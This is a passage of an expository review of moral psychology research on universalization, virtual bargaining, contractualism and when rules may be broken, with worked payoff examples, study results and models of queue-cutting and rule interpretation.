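$$u = (1-k)\,\pi(x,y) + k\,\pi(x,x)$$

where $\pi(x,y)$ is what a player earns by using strategy $x$ against someone who uses $y$, and $k$ is the weight on what the player would earn if the other person used $x$ too. Among the 112 people whose choices gave usable estimates, $k$ averaged 0.13, with a median of 0.10.

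That is a small weight. Suppose two players each earn 75 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 90 and leaves the other with 10. A player with a $k$ of 0.1 who expects the other to cooperate values cooperating at 75 and defecting at 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84, so they defect. Universalization alone would lead them to cooperate only if their $k$ were above 0.25.

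This version of universalization counts only the player's own earnings, unlike the judgments in the tour-boat story. The player also imagines the other person actually using the same strategy, not just feeling free to. This difference matters little in these games, because everyone wants money and is therefore an interested party. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) combines the same kind of reasoning with social preferences to explain why people reject offers in the ultimatum game, even though a rejection leaves both players with less. The combination accounts for some results that earlier models didn't.

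### Cases that suit the model

Levine and colleagues chose threshold problems because universalization makes distinctive predictions there, and they don't claim that people mainly judge this way. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how often people universalize in other situations. The stories also had to rule out the usual worry that others will copy John. In the four experiments that asked adults for moral judgments about such stories, between 34% and 50% of participants failed the checks. Excluding them makes the test cleaner, but in real life, people who doubt that others will hold back have a good outcome-based reason to object.

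Even in real threshold problems, many people don't seem to universalize. Levine suggested to MIT News that, with climate change, people may not know enough about the harm that would follow. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tried supplying that information to language-model agents that share a resource. Culture may also matter. The children came from one Boston park, and all but one of the people who judged the queue-leavers had grown up in the United States. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) lists cultural variation in this kind of reasoning as an open question.

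### How the description of the act changes the verdict

Before anyone can ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do "that", they have to decide what "that" is. John's act fits many descriptions, and with the numbers used above they lead to different predictions:

| What everyone feels free to do | How many would do it | Predicted acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Use the hook | 20 | 44% |
| Use the hook on July 17 if one's name is John | 1 | 76% |
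| Use the hook after checking that at most one other person will | 2 | 76% |

Levine and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare it to inferring a general rule from a single example. The size principle would make it worse, because it favors the narrowest rule that fits the example, which is the one about people named John. In an earlier conference abstract, *What if everybody did that?*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues described universalizing over everyone who is "similarly situated" to the person acting. That excludes names and dates, which don't affect the fish.

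It doesn't exclude the third description, because whether others will use the hook determines whether the fish survive, and John did check. If everyone felt free to use the hook on that condition, the stock would survive, so universalization would permit John to use it however many people are interested. It would then make the same prediction as the outcome model. Some of the 55% in study 4a who always answered "acceptable" may therefore have asked "What if everyone did that?" about the conditional rule, rather than ignoring the question. Researchers could test this by asking participants which rule they think John is following before asking whether he may use the hook.

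The conditional rule also has a practical gap, because it doesn't settle which two people may use the hook when all twenty want it and the lake can support only two users. The group would have to draw lots, take turns or pay the others to go without.

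## Virtual bargaining: judging by the agreement people would reach

If all twenty people at the lake want the new hook, they have something to bargain about. Bargaining theory is an attempt to predict the deal they would make. Virtual bargaining is the proposal that people often imagine such a deal and act or judge by it without actually negotiating.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that rational bargainers will choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains:

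$$(u_1 - d_1)\times(u_2 - d_2)$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what the two people get under the deal, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are what they would get without one. Nash derived the formula from a few conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, such as that no other possible deal would make one person better off without making the other worse off.

Suppose Maya and Tom have ten tokens to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each token is worth $1 to Maya and $2 to Tom.

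| Tokens to Maya | Tokens to Tom | Sum of gains | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 17 | 42 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| 7 | 3 | 13 | 42 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Maximizing the sum gives Tom everything, because he gets more out of each token. The product is highest when they take five each. This would still be true if a token were worth $200 to Tom, because the change would multiply every product in the table by the same amount. The solution gives them unequal gains, $10 for Tom and $5 for Maya.

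A person's outside option is what they would get without a deal. If Maya could get $4 elsewhere, the product would be highest with seven tokens for her and three for Tom. Her alternative gives her more bargaining power, since people who need a deal less can get better terms. In *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, Le Pargneux and Cushman trace this power to how much each person has at stake and how good their alternatives are.

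### Agreements that nobody makes

*Virtual bargaining* (Misyak and Chater, 2014) uses these ideas to explain how people coordinate without communicating. Game theorists usually predict that players will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, but many games have more than one. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first gets 10 and the second gets 9. If both choose B, they get 1 and 11, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. But the first player would never agree to B if they could talk, and both players know this, so they both choose A.

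The sum of the payoffs is also higher for A, so this game can't distinguish bargaining from maximizing the total. Misyak and Chater therefore describe another game, in which the two equilibria pay (5, 5) and (10, 1). The unequal outcome has the higher sum (11 against 10), but the equal one has the higher product (25 against 10). They base their claim that players would choose (5, 5) on intuition about what real bargainers would accept.

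Misyak and Chater ran an experiment on a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The variant adds a third move, which is to cooperate and set a booby trap. The trap takes 1 point from its owner and leaves anyone who defects against it with −100. Two defectors get 20 each, two cooperators get 30, and two players who set traps get 29. Setting traps is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain a point by leaving the trap out. But leaving it out wouldn't hurt the other player. Misyak and Chater count a bargain as feasible if neither player can exploit it, so this one qualifies. People's choices fitted this account better than the equilibrium, in which both defect. The theory does not explain why people so often cooperate in the ordinary game, where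 a cooperator has no protection.

*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* objects that an agreement nobody has made gives players no reason to expect each other to keep it. The paper cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who said that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. This is a problem for players who have to rely on each other, but it matters less to an onlooker who only wants to know whether someone affected by an act would have objected.

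### Painting the neighbour's house

A stranger offers Hank $1 million to paint his neighbour's house blue. The neighbour is on holiday and can't be reached, and the stranger wants an answer today. The usual rule is that only owners may alter their property. But if Hank and his neighbour could talk, the neighbour would probably agree in return for some of the money.

In Study 1, Levine and colleagues varied the offer and the damage. They divided 360 people into six equal groups. In five groups the stranger offered between $100 and $1 million, and in the sixth he threatened to kill Hank's son. Each participant judged ten requests, from painting the neighbour's mailbox to demolishing his house, and then said how much Hank would owe the neighbour. Another 100 people estimated the least that Hank would accept for the same damage to his own property. The researchers used the 90th percentile of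 these estimates because they assumed that someone who can't ask permission should be able to satisfy almost anyone.

| Model | Larger offer | Greater damage | What Hank owes his neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | No effect | No effect | No prediction |
| Lenient rule | No effect | Less acceptable | No prediction |
| Total wealth | More acceptable | Less acceptable | Any amount |
| Total welfare, where money matters less to the rich | More acceptable | Less acceptable | About half, whatever the damage |
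| Hank's concern for his neighbour | More acceptable | Less acceptable | Compensation |
| Agreement | More acceptable | Less acceptable | Compensation or half |

When the offer is too small to cover the damage, the last two models predict that Hank owes all of it.

A larger offer made the act more acceptable on average, and greater damage made it less acceptable, so neither rule model can explain the averages. But about 60% of participants rejected every request they saw, as the strict rule predicts. Acceptance rarely exceeded 50% except when the stranger threatened Hank's son.

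The agreement model is also less complete than these trends suggest. In Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*, a conference paper that first reported this experiment, the model was

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\text{offer}-\beta\,\times\,\text{compensation})}}$$

where β allows for the neighbour's trouble and upset, and γ is how strongly the surplus sways the verdict. If the offer more than covers the damage, multiplying both by ten increases the surplus and should make the act more acceptable. The 2024 regression, which used logarithms of both amounts, implies the opposite. Its coefficient was 0.136 for the offer and −0.212 for compensation, so multiplying both by ten makes the act less acceptable. Among the 123 people who didn't reject everything, the coefficients were 0.073 and −0.359. Damage therefore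 seems to count against an act even when Hank could easily pay for it, which suggests that the lenient rule also influences people who make exceptions.

The answers about money are better evidence of bargaining. Many participants said that Hank owed half of what he received, whatever the damage. When the offer was $10,000 or more, most of the other answers rose with the compensation people would demand, but they did not when the offer was $100 or $1,000, which would rarely cover the damage. No single rival model predicts this combination.

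These answers don't all match the Nash solution. If Hank receives $1 million and the neighbour needs $10,000 to be no worse off, the product of their gains is highest when the neighbour gets $505,000. Bare compensation is the worst deal the neighbour could accept, and it makes the product zero because he gains nothing. Participants seem to agree that the neighbour must not lose by the deal, but they disagree about how much of the profit he could have bargained for.

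### Who gets the money

The 2018 conference paper tested whether participants thought that anyone with a sudden fortune should share it with an unlucky neighbour. In this version, the house was painted blue by mistake and a stranger happened to give Hank $1 million with no conditions. Participants were about as likely to say that Hank should give the neighbour something as when he had painted the house for money, but the amounts were mostly small, enough to repaint the house. Hardly anyone suggested an even split, which had been a common answer in the original version. So people seem to think Hank should give the neighbour half only when he needed the neighbour's permission.

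Study 2 of the 2024 paper made a similar comparison within one story. Hank can earn $1 million by painting the house of Steve, a stranger whose name he has picked from the phone book. He has also read about Carol, whose house somebody painted by mistake. The analysis covered 163 people, who chose the most morally acceptable option:

| What Hank should do | Participants |
|---|---|
| Accept and pay only Steve | 42% |
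| Refuse | 42% |
| Accept and pay both Steve and Carol | 10% |
| Accept and keep everything | 4% |
| Accept and give the money to charity | 2% |
| Accept and pay only Carol | 0% |

Someone who wanted to maximize welfare would choose charity, since $1 million does more good there than it does for a homeowner. Someone who simply cared about both strangers would treat Steve and Carol alike. These results are strong evidence against both models. But a rule that people must pay for damage they cause would also lead people to favour Steve, and so would a wish to avoid making him angry. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that a theory that treats anger as a way of bargaining for better treatment makes many of the same predictions as theirs.

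Studies 3a and 3b tested whether it matters how reasonable the neighbour is. Some participants read that he was very reasonable and would probably agree, especially if it left him better off. Others read that he was unreasonable and very protective of his house, and would probably refuse even if he thought he would gain. Study 3a, with 145 people, was inconclusive. In Study 3b, with 582, participants were clearly more likely to choose to accept the offer and share the money when the neighbour was reasonable. The statistics for the combined sample imply a difference of at most about 30 percentage points.

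A rule about paying for damage doesn't easily explain this, because the house ends up equally blue. The result also bears on which kind of contractualism people follow. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it, so an unreasonable objection shouldn't count, but many participants apparently counted it. However, participants learned from the story whether the neighbour would agree, so they didn't need to simulate a negotiation. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people care about likely consent than it is of how they work it out.

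There is a little direct evidence of what people think about. When the 2018 paper asked 24 people to explain what Hank should do, about three quarters said he should accept, and 61% of those spontaneously mentioned paying the neighbour. Nearly all said they would be satisfied with half if they were the neighbour. Yet only 43% thought it would be ethical for Hank to accept. One participant wrote, "It's not ethical but who cares it's a million dollars". Evidently, people can expect someone to agree and still see an objection to acting without that agreement.

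### Real tickets and real money

People may give unusual answers when the stakes are hypothetical millions, so *Contractualist Moral Decision Making* (Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun, 2021) turned Hank's dilemma into a game with prizes. Player 1 starts with three lottery tickets and player 2 with two. Player 1 can release five more tickets, but only by destroying one of player 2's. Player 1 may refuse, keep the five, donate them, or split them with player 2. The researchers designed the game so that donating the five tickets would maximize the players' total expected payoff.

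If player 1 passes on $x$ of the five tickets, player 1 gains $5-x$ and player 2 gains $x-1$, because one ticket is gone. The product of the two gains is highest when $x$ is 3, which gives each player a gain of two. Player 2 would be worse off with no tickets and no better off with one.

The poster reports three experiments with 2,764 people. Most participants thought splitting was the most acceptable option. When they chose for themselves, many split and many kept everything, while far fewer refused or donated. Choices and judgments were more contractualist when the game made it clearer that player 2 was affected. In the third experiment, imagining that the two players could talk and decide together led more people to make contractualist choices.

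That last result suggests that imagining a conversation can change what people do. But if they had already been imagining one, the instruction should have made little difference. Many may have split the tickets because it seemed fair, without simulating anything.

The conclusions became more cautious before publication. *Contractualist Concerns Shape Moral Decisions and Moral Judgments* (Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun, 2022) reported five preregistered experiments with 3,636 people and concluded that concerns such as consent and mutual interest "heavily shape" decisions in the game. The published version, *Contractualist tendencies and reasoning in moral judgment and decision making* (2024), reported five experiments with 4,103 people. Many participants made characteristically contractualist choices, but the evidence from a second task was only consistent with agreement-based reasoning influencing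 some of them.

### Differences between people

In *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted a probabilistic model to people's judgments of a case that could be decided either by a standard rule or by virtual bargaining. About a third of participants followed the rule when little was at stake and switched to bargaining when the stakes were high. Another third always followed the rule, and the rest always bargained. A model in which people bargain when the stakes are low and follow the rule when they are high did not fit the data.

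An illustrative equation shows how the three groups differ:

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = w(s)\,P_{\text{bargain}} + \big(1-w(s)\big)\,P_{\text{rule}}$$

Here $w(s)$ is the probability that someone uses virtual bargaining when the stakes are $s$. It is always 0 for strict rule-followers and always 1 for consistent bargainers, and it rises with the stakes for those who switch. If the rule forbids an act that the bargain would allow, average acceptance rises from about one third to about two thirds as the stakes increase, although two thirds of people never change their answer.

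In the story about Hank, a larger offer raises the stakes and also makes the neighbour more likely to agree. It could make the act more acceptable to people who are already bargaining, or lead more people to bargain. The regressions provide some evidence of both effects, because the coefficient for the offer fell by about half when the researchers excluded everyone who had rejected all ten requests. The wider theory, resource-rational contractualism, tries to explain why people would save the more demanding method for important cases.

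### An evolved sense of fairness

A judgment can match a bargain even if nobody has imagined one. A taste for sugar leads people to high-energy foods without any calorie counting, and a sense of fairness might lead them to mutually beneficial deals in the same way. The evolutionary theorist Jean-Baptiste André and his colleagues hold roughly this view. According to Le Pargneux's review, they argue that natural selection shaped the moral sense to find ways for people to benefit one another. In their account, the moral sense computes the mutual obligations that would produce the most benefit if everyone complied, and marks violations as wrong.

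If the Nash product is the measure of mutual benefit, the evolutionary theory predicts that five tokens each will seem fair for Maya and Tom. Virtual bargaining predicts the same verdict, but in that theory people reach it by considering what the two would agree to. The evolutionary theory explains why people have the moral sense they have, and that moral sense could work unconsciously, without any imagined negotiation. Culture could produce similar judgments by preserving norms that resemble good bargains.

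Familiar situations can't distinguish the two accounts, because people could already judge them by an inherited sense of fairness or a local custom. Hank's case is a better test because few people have received such an offer from a stranger. An even better test would introduce a new fact that changes what two people would agree to but not how fair the outcome looks. The neighbour's stubbornness comes close to this, so Study 3b is some of the better evidence that people think about agreement itself.

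### When bargaining power counts

Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well, and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Suppose the ring is worth 1,000 to Frank, the watch is worth 10 to Sam, and whoever climbs down loses 5.

| Who climbs down | Frank's gain | Sam's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 995 | 10 | 1,005 | 9,950 |
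| Sam | 1,000 | 5 | 1,005 | 5,000 |

Total welfare is the same either way, but the Nash solution sends Frank. He needs the deal more, so he has less bargaining power.

The story comes from five preregistered experiments that Le Pargneux and Cushman ran with 3,025 people in the United States. Participants thought it more appropriate for the stronger party, such as Sam, than for the weaker one to refuse the unpleasant job or ask the other to do it. The same held when one person had better alternatives than the other. In an example described by The Psychologist, either George or Brian has to spend a day driving to the other's office to close a business deal. George's business is at risk without the deal, whereas Brian could make a similar one with somebody else. Participants thought it more appropriate for George to drive.

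The size of the advantage didn't seem to matter, although the researchers had expected it to. This doesn't count heavily against the Nash solution, because when one person has to do the whole job and it would be equally burdensome for either, the solution always favours sending whoever has more to gain, however small the difference. But a simple rule that the person with more to gain should do the work would give the same answers, so people could have reached them without simulating a bargain.

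Holding the weaker party to stricter standards seems to conflict with the common view that the worse off deserve more help. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, suggest that which party people favor depends on whether the two parties have to reach an agreement. Suppose Lena and Omar can share $100 if they agree on a split. If they don't agree, Lena can get $40 elsewhere and Omar gets nothing, so the Nash solution gives her $70 and him $30. Now suppose Lena already has $40 and Omar has nothing, and a donor decides how to share $100 between them. To make them equally well off, the donor would give her $30 and him $70.

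Participants' judgments reversed in this way. When two people had to agree to a take-it-or-leave-it offer or were trading with a third party, most participants thought the morally best split favoured the person in the stronger position, and classic bargaining models predicted their answers precisely. In a donation, they favoured equality or the person who was worse off. *Hard bargains and even splits* found the same pattern among 6,304 people in nine countries. Egalitarian intuitions therefore limit where virtual bargaining applies, but they don't refute it. The theory also needs to explain how people decide which kind of situation they are in. For example, a landlord and a tenant with nowhere else to go are negotiating, yet many people would see the tenant's hardship as a reason to charge less.

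### Deals made for want of anything better

A traveller is dying of thirst in a desert with $10,000 on her. The only other person for miles has spare water that cost him $1. If her life is worth $1 million to her, the product of their gains is about 99 million at a price of $100 and about 9.9 billion at $10,000. The Nash solution maximizes this product, so she hands over all her money. Most people would surely call this extortion, even though she would agree to it and both would be better off than without a deal.

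Threats cause a similar problem. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes a gangster and his sidekick approaching a restaurant table. Both know that the gangster would win any negotiation, so he heads for the best seat and the sidekick for the worst. Virtual bargaining explains their behaviour well, but that doesn't mean the gangster deserves the better seat, because his power comes from what he might do if the sidekick refused.

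Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue in *The missing moral content in contractarian models* that unequal interactions require standards of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest. One such standard comes from Rawls's version of contractualism, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. If neither person knew who would be thirsty, both would want the water to be cheap, because they would already risk dying and a high price would only add the risk of losing their savings.

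A psychological model could adopt this by assuming that people imagine a bargain made before anyone was in trouble. But Sam and Frank could also have agreed before either dropped anything, and participants still gave Sam the benefit of his stronger position. If a modeler can choose between the earlier bargain and the present one after seeing the answers, the model can explain almost any verdict, much as someone who universalizes can change the result by redescribing the act. A better model would predict which bargain people will imagine, perhaps from how desperate the weaker party is or who caused the desperation.

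Some of those affected can't bargain. A cow has nothing to offer a farmer for better treatment, and people born in 200 years can't refuse to cooperate with anyone alive today. If including them brings the other side no gain, no deal is better for that side than its outside option. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that ordinary judgments about both groups are hard for the contractualist theory to explain, and that its proponents underestimate how much rival theories can explain. People who love animals could bargain on their behalf, but then cruelty to an animal nobody cared about would be acceptable. Giving weight to the welfare of animals and people not yet born explains these judgments more directly.

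### Guessing what someone would accept

Even when people are equals, one may not know what the other would agree to. *How could we make a social robot?* points out that a psychologist can describe virtual bargaining as a simulation of real bargaining and leave others to explain how real bargaining works, but an engineer needs a procedure. The paper cites a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that agreeing on the sale of even a single good can be hard when neither side knows what the good is worth to the other. Each side has a reason to misstate its price, so a sale that would benefit both may fall through.

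Hank can't ask his neighbour what price he would accept, and he has a financial incentive to guess low. Levine and colleagues imagine someone in his position thinking, "I bet my neighbor wants bleach spilled on his lawn!" An honest person can also guess wrong, especially when an act affects many people whose wishes conflict. A rule against touching other people's property protects the neighbour from both kinds of mistake. Some of the participants who rejected every offer, even for painting a mailbox blue, may have had this in mind.

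## When people judge that a rule may be broken

Many of the people who read about Hank thought that he could sometimes alter or damage his neighbour's property without permission. They presumably approve of the rule that protects property, so they must have some way of deciding when it may be broken. Researchers have studied these decisions mostly with less serious rules, such as "no cutting in line" and "no shoes in the house".

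### Breaches, exceptions and loopholes

"He broke the rule, but it was fine" can describe several situations, and only some of them involve breaking a rule:

- A justified breach: a man with a nosebleed takes napkins from a café where he has bought nothing. The rule against taking other people's things covers him, but he has a good enough reason to break it.
- A built-in exception: in the 2020 lockdown, nobody in Scotland could leave home without a "reasonable excuse". *The Cost of Coronavirus Obligations* notes that the regulations listed such excuses, including getting food, so someone out buying bread broke no rule.
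- A case the rule was never meant to cover: Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, imagine that John bans shoes in his home to keep it clean. A friend wants to try on a brand-new pair indoors.
- A loophole: another friend, who knows why John made the rule, walks barefoot through mud and then comes in.

The boundaries are not sharp, because an exception for a "reasonable excuse" leaves so much to judgment that it could cover nearly any justified breach. But whether an act falls under an exception or is a justified breach can affect what the person owes afterwards. The shopper owes nothing, while the man with the nosebleed should perhaps offer to pay for the napkins, as many people thought Hank should pay his neighbour.

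All four situations can arise when people wait in line. Someone about to vomit cuts the line for the bathroom. An airport sign lets passengers whose flights leave soon go to the front. A customer at a deli asks for a clean spoon without waiting. A man who has waited his turn orders sandwiches for nine friends who have just arrived.

### Who may cut in line

For *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, researchers recruited 407 people and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about one place: a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In every scenario, someone had a reason to cut in line, and participants said whether cutting was acceptable. They also rated how it would affect the cutter, the first, middle and last people in line, and everyone in line combined. They were then asked what would happen if everyone in that situation cut. The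 researchers themselves recorded whether the cutter wanted the line's main service, such as buying food.

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to a line in a classroom. It reports that 88% of 86 people would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order first. Only 5% would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours go to the front.

Average judgments for many scenarios fell in between. The researchers took this as a sign that people don't follow a simple rule such as "cut only if you don't want the main service", but the averages would also fall in between if some people followed that rule and others followed a stricter one. The diabetic's case is better evidence, because she wants the main service and most people say she may cut.

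People's verdicts correlated most strongly with their ratings about everyone cutting. The benefit to the cutter seemed to have no influence, which is surprising given the sympathy for the diabetic. This may be because the test compared participants who had rated the same scenario differently. The results suggest that those who thought a particular cutter would gain a lot were no more lenient than those who thought she would gain a little, but need could still explain why people treat the diabetic differently from the traveller.

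A later summary of *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* reports how well such information predicts individual verdicts. The researchers' model divided the ratings into quartiles and predicted the most common answer for each combination of circumstances. It was right 79% of the time, and so was the best of the standard machine-learning methods tested. The published error rates imply that always guessing "no" would be right about 58% of the time. However, the model also used the place and the reason for cutting, so its accuracy doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

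### Calculating the effects of leaving the line

A participant who dislikes an act may also rate its effects as worse. Kwon and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the effects directly from their animations of characters queuing for water. Their measure of total welfare is

$$\Delta W = \frac{\sum_i C_i(\text{all queue}) - \sum_i C_i(\text{one leaves})}{C_{\text{last}}(\text{all queue})}$$

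where $C_i$ is the time that character $i$ needs to fetch water. Dividing by the last character's time makes large and small maps comparable. A second measure counts how many places the others lose:

$$\text{Lost places} = \sum_i \max\big(O_i(\text{one leaves}) - O_i(\text{all queue}),\ 0\big)$$

Here $O_i$ is character $i$'s finishing position. To measure universalizability, the researchers recalculated $\Delta W$ for simulations in which everyone felt free to leave the line.

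Suppose three characters would finish in 10, 14 and 18 steps if they all queued. If the last one leaves the line, that character finishes in 10 steps and the others are delayed to 12 and 16. Total time falls from 42 to 38, so $\Delta W$ is 4/18, or 0.22, but the other two lose a place each. If all three left and got in one another's way, they might finish in 16, 18 and 20 steps, and $\Delta W$ would be −0.67. The effect on total welfare therefore counts in favour of the last character leaving the line, while the lost places and universalizability count against it.

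Two further measures were the total delay to those who were slowed down, and the change in the gap between the first and last finishers. A linear model used all five to predict the average verdict on each of 39 animations. The researchers then removed one measure at a time:

| Measure removed | Correlation with verdicts | Akaike score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 314 |
| Universalizability | 0.84 | 326 |
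| Lost places | 0.83 | 328 |
| Total welfare | 0.85 | 323 |
| Total delay | 0.88 | 317 |
| Gap between first and last | 0.87 | 318 |

Universalizability and lost places matter about equally here, and total welfare matters a little less. Total delay was not a significant predictor in the full model. The gap was significant, but oddly, a wider gap predicted that the act would be judged more acceptable. This effect is probably a by-product of fitting five overlapping measures to 39 averages, since the gap on its own had almost no relation to verdicts (a correlation of 0.17).

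Participants judged it wrong for a character in one animation to slip in at the front of a narrow path, even though this raised total welfare, made finishing times more equal and delayed the others only slightly. Kwon and colleagues attribute this judgment largely to universalization, because chaos would follow if everyone did the same. But the character also pushed in ahead of others, and participants may have objected to that.

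No participant condemned every departure from the line. Lost places significantly predicted the verdicts of 59% of participants, total welfare those of 51%, total delay those of 31% and the gap those of 26%. Because universalizability also significantly predicted the verdicts of most participants, many people must be combining it with some concern for actual effects.

### Letting the desperate go first

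People in a line might agree to let a desperate person through if they could expect the same favour when they were desperate themselves. White, Bhui and colleagues (2024), in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, built a model of line-cutting on this idea. They took the mathematics from Allon and Hanany, who had worked out when such an arrangement is stable among selfish people who queue repeatedly:

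$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; \frac{c_L}{c_H - c_L} \times \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

In this condition, $c_H$ is how much waiting burdens someone in a hurry, $c_L$ is how much it burdens someone who isn't, and $\alpha$ is how often people are in a hurry. Patience, $\delta$, is how much people value future visits compared with this one.

With a patience of 0.9, the left side is 9. If waiting is six times as bad for people in a hurry as for others, and half of all visits are hurried, the right side is 1/5 × 4 = 0.8 and the arrangement holds. If only one visit in 50 is hurried, the right side rises to 10.2 and the arrangement fails, because people need the favour too rarely for granting it to be worthwhile. It also fails if nearly everyone is in a hurry, because those who aren't would face constant requests. A rare emergency can still qualify if it is serious enough. If waiting is 100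 times as bad for the one visitor in 50 who is in a hurry, the right side is only 0.5.

White and colleagues call the left side minus the right side the equilibrium strength, $E$. They combined it with the purpose of a line, which they summarise as "If you pay the cost of waiting in line, you should get the reward". Their stories involve children queuing for a snack, and the model is

$$P(\text{permissible}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1E + w_2s)}}$$

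where $s$ is 1 if the child would get a snack by cutting and 0 if not, as when a girl who already has her snack only wants a napkin. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are fitted to people's answers, while participants' ratings of how badly off the child would be, and how often such things happen, supply the values for $E$.

In the first study, with 48 people after exclusions, the researchers compared models by the Bayesian information criterion, which is closely related to the Akaike score; lower scores are again better. The model with only the game scored 0.9, the one with only the snack term −12.5, and the one with both −21.2. The line's purpose therefore contributed more to the predictions, although adding the game improved them.

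The second study, with 200 people, added children who had already incurred some of the cost or received some of the reward. In one story, a boy has waited his full turn, but half the cookies in his bag are crushed. The new term, $w_3\,s\,(r-c)$, subtracts the cost incurred ($c$ = 1 for the boy) from the reward received ($r$ = 0.5). Adding it improved the score from −1.4 to −16.0, so people seem to care how much a child is still owed. In another story, a girl waits until she is halfway along the line, then leaves to play with toys. If she has incurred half the cost and received nothing, $r-c$ is also −0.5, but the model has no term for her choice to give up her place.

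In both studies, the best model's predictions correlated above 0.9 with average judgments. The researchers calculated this on the stories they had used to fit the weights, so the model might do worse on new ones. A linear regression on the same ratings, without the game's formula, scored somewhat worse (−16.1 and −10.5). This is only modest evidence for the formula, because the regressions' scores also included a penalty for an extra parameter.

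### The letter and the purpose of a rule

Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether a rule's wording or its purpose determines what it forbids. In 1958, H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated a rule against vehicles in a park. Hart thought the word "vehicle" settled the clear cases, such as ordinary cars. Fuller asked about a group who wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it endangers nobody, and Fuller thought the rule obviously didn't forbid it.

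Struchiner and colleagues studied the dispute experimentally. In their second study, 200 people read about four rules, concerning shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. Participants knew the purpose of each rule and said whether someone had broken the rule. In *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models*, Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues (2024) gave similar cases to 119 people, who had to answer within eight seconds.

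| What the act goes against | Example | "Violated": Struchiner and colleagues | "Violated": Engelmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and purpose | Muddy shoes in the house | 93% | 95% |
| Letter only | New shoes, clean floor | 62% | 65% |
| Purpose only | Bare feet, dirty floor | 22% | 26% |
| Neither | Bare feet, clean floor | 4% | 4% |

Both the letter and the purpose of a rule affect people's judgments, but the letter matters more. The same was true of participants with legal training. The one exception in the first experiment was the rule against vehicles in the park. The case meant to break only the letter of that rule involved a toy car, which most people didn't consider a vehicle.

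An act can violate a rule and still be acceptable, so these figures don't measure permissibility. Jin and colleagues asked participants whether acts were acceptable. In their stories, a summer camp bans "cannonballing" into the pool, either because the splashes ruin children's art or because the noise distracts the children. In one story the ban protects the art, and a small girl's jump is quiet but makes a big splash. Her jump violates both the rule's wording and its purpose, yet 32% of participants said it was OK. About 70% said a jump was OK when the ban was about noise and a child needed to escape from a bee.

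A "purpose only" act isn't necessarily a loophole, either. In one of Engelmann and colleagues' examples, a barefoot guest's bleeding toe stains the carpet. This is an accident, whereas John's friend uses the wording of the rule to do what she knows John doesn't want. To tell the two apart, an onlooker has to infer what each person understood and intended. Engelmann and colleagues cite research by Bridgers and colleagues (2023) on loopholes, which they describe as seeming compliance that undermines a rule's deeper spirit. Their own experiments don't separate loopholes from accidents, so the 26% is weak evidence of how harshly people judge someone who exploits a loophole.

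A rule's letter and purpose together don't explain every verdict. In Struchiner and colleagues' first study, 272 people considered a restaurant that bans dogs because one had annoyed the customers. Of those who judged a quiet dog in a handbag, 90% said it violated the rule, but only 48% of those who judged a guide dog said the same. Participants agreed that both were dogs and that neither bothered anyone much. Perhaps they knew that guide dogs are usually exempt, or thought that a blind customer's need should count.

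### Good purposes, bad people and quick answers

Earlier research on letter and purpose, including a 2019 study by Bregant and colleagues, had used only well-meant rules. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues asked 127 law students about malicious rules too. For example, a power plant admits only trained staff to its control room, either for safety or to hide inhumane research. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated how much they agreed that someone had violated the rule. When the rule's purpose was good, acts that went against only the purpose averaged 3.96, compared with 1.62 for acts that went against neither letter nor purpose. When the purpose was bad, the averages were 2.30 and 1.83, a difference too small to be reliable. People therefore count a rule's purpose when they approve of it, rather than simply deferring to what the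 rule-maker wanted.

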